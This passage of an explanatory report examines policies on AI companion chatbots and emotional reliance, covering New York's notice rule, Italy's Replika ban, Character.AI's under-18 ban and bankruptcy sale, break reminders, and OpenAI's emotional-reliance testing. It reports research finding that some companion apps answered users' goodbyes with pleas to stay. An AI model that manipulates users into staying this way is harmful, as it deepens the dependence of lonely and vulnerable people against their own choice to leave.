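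Most use is also too short to reach the three-hour interval. People in the 28-day ChatGPT trial averaged about five minutes a day. Marta, the invented nurse who relies on Replika around her night shifts, never talks to it for more than 20 minutes at a time, so she would see New York's notice when a conversation starts but never the repeat. A teenager who chatted for seven hours without stopping would get reminders at three hours and at six under a three-hour rule, and telling him to take a break would at least address the right problem.

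A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could also make someone feel more alone if they have just described wanting to die and confide only in the chatbot. To address this, the laws require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Those referrals may save lives without making anyone less reliant on a chatbot.

Italy's restriction goes much further, because it stops the service instead of adding a notice to it. The authority fined Luka for using people's data without a proper legal basis and for failing to check ages. Boles reported in September 2026 that the app was still banned there. In principle, the ban gives researchers a rare chance to compare users who lost Replika completely with users elsewhere who lost one feature. They have published plenty about the second group, but apparently nothing comparable about the first. Italians who were attached to Replika may have recovered,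 moved to other apps or found a way round the ban.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is a company rule, though lawsuits and regulators did a lot to bring it about. Fortune (2025) reported the announcement on October 29, 2025, along with a new age-checking system. The ban took effect on November 25. eSafety also mentions a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, which the company presented as a step towards the full ban. Teenagers could still read their old conversations and make videos with the characters.

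The company explained its decision by citing questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which put the number affected by the decision at about 10% of 20 million users. That concern goes beyond sexual or violent messages, because a lonely 15-year-old can still end up talking to no one except a chatbot character, even a perfectly polite one.

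How well the ban works depends on whether the company can identify teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks from the start, though child-safety advocates praised the decision. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes enforcement as weak and notes that users can sign up with a false age. Its evidence that teenagers still get in is anecdotal and comes largely from their presence on TikTok. The most attached teenagers also have the strongest motive to lie about their age, so the ban may work best on less attached teenagers, who need it less.

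No published study seems to have measured teenagers' reliance before and after the ban. Some users whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied said that age restrictions had taken away something that helped them cope, while some teenagers in the earlier study said that restrictions had helped them stop. Both groups chose to write about their experience, so neither study would include a teenager who moved to another chatbot without posting about it. That teenager would also look like a success in Character.AI's own records.

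Adult users faced a possible interruption of their own when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. It kept the service and subscriptions running, linked to sources of support, and reminded users that they could export their data. For about seven weeks, anyone attached to a character had to consider losing it, but they had time to save the conversations and more warning than Replika's users had in 2023.

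The sale has also raised the problem of who gets users' conversations. On November 30, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale of users' chats. Two days later, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform. Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will transfer with the platform so that people can continue without a break, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Accounts belonging to under-18s will not be transferred.

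As of December 5, the platform is still running. The sale needs court approval and is expected to close around December 31. If it goes through on these terms, teenagers who could still reread their old chats will probably lose those too. Keeping intimate messages from a new owner is a sensible way to protect children, but it may also be a second loss for some of them.

### Break prompts and tests for emotional reliance

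Since late 2024, Character.AI has shown all users a reminder after an hour of chatting, as TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported when the company announced it. OpenAI added prompts to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Both companies added these reminders voluntarily and can remove them. Neither seems to have published evidence that they reduce emotional reliance rather than just shorten sessions.

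Shorter sessions might not mean less reliance, because someone can stop when prompted and return an hour later for comfort. The chatbot's replies may also discourage users from stopping. De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps that responded to users' goodbyes with pleas to stay, and a reminder in a grey box is probably less persuasive than a character who seems hurt.

OpenAI has also tried to change ChatGPT's replies so that they support users without encouraging them to prefer ChatGPT to people. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs on new models. In its automated test on a set of difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. The company also estimated that undesired replies had fallen by about 80% in actual use.

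These are large improvements in what the chatbot writes, but they don't show whether users came to rely on it less. A user could keep seeking comfort from replies that always recommend calling a friend. Kirk and colleagues' trial is a reason to expect some effect, since people who talked to a less warm chatbot were less sad when the conversations ended. But those people were new to the chatbot and had no existing relationship with it to lose. Someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year could experience a less warm version as a friend turning cold.

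A company can treat new and existing users differently, as Luka did in March 2023 when it restored erotic role-play only for people who had already joined. This spared attached users further distress and kept new users from getting used to the feature. It also returned the people who were probably most reliant on Replika to the version that had made them reliant.
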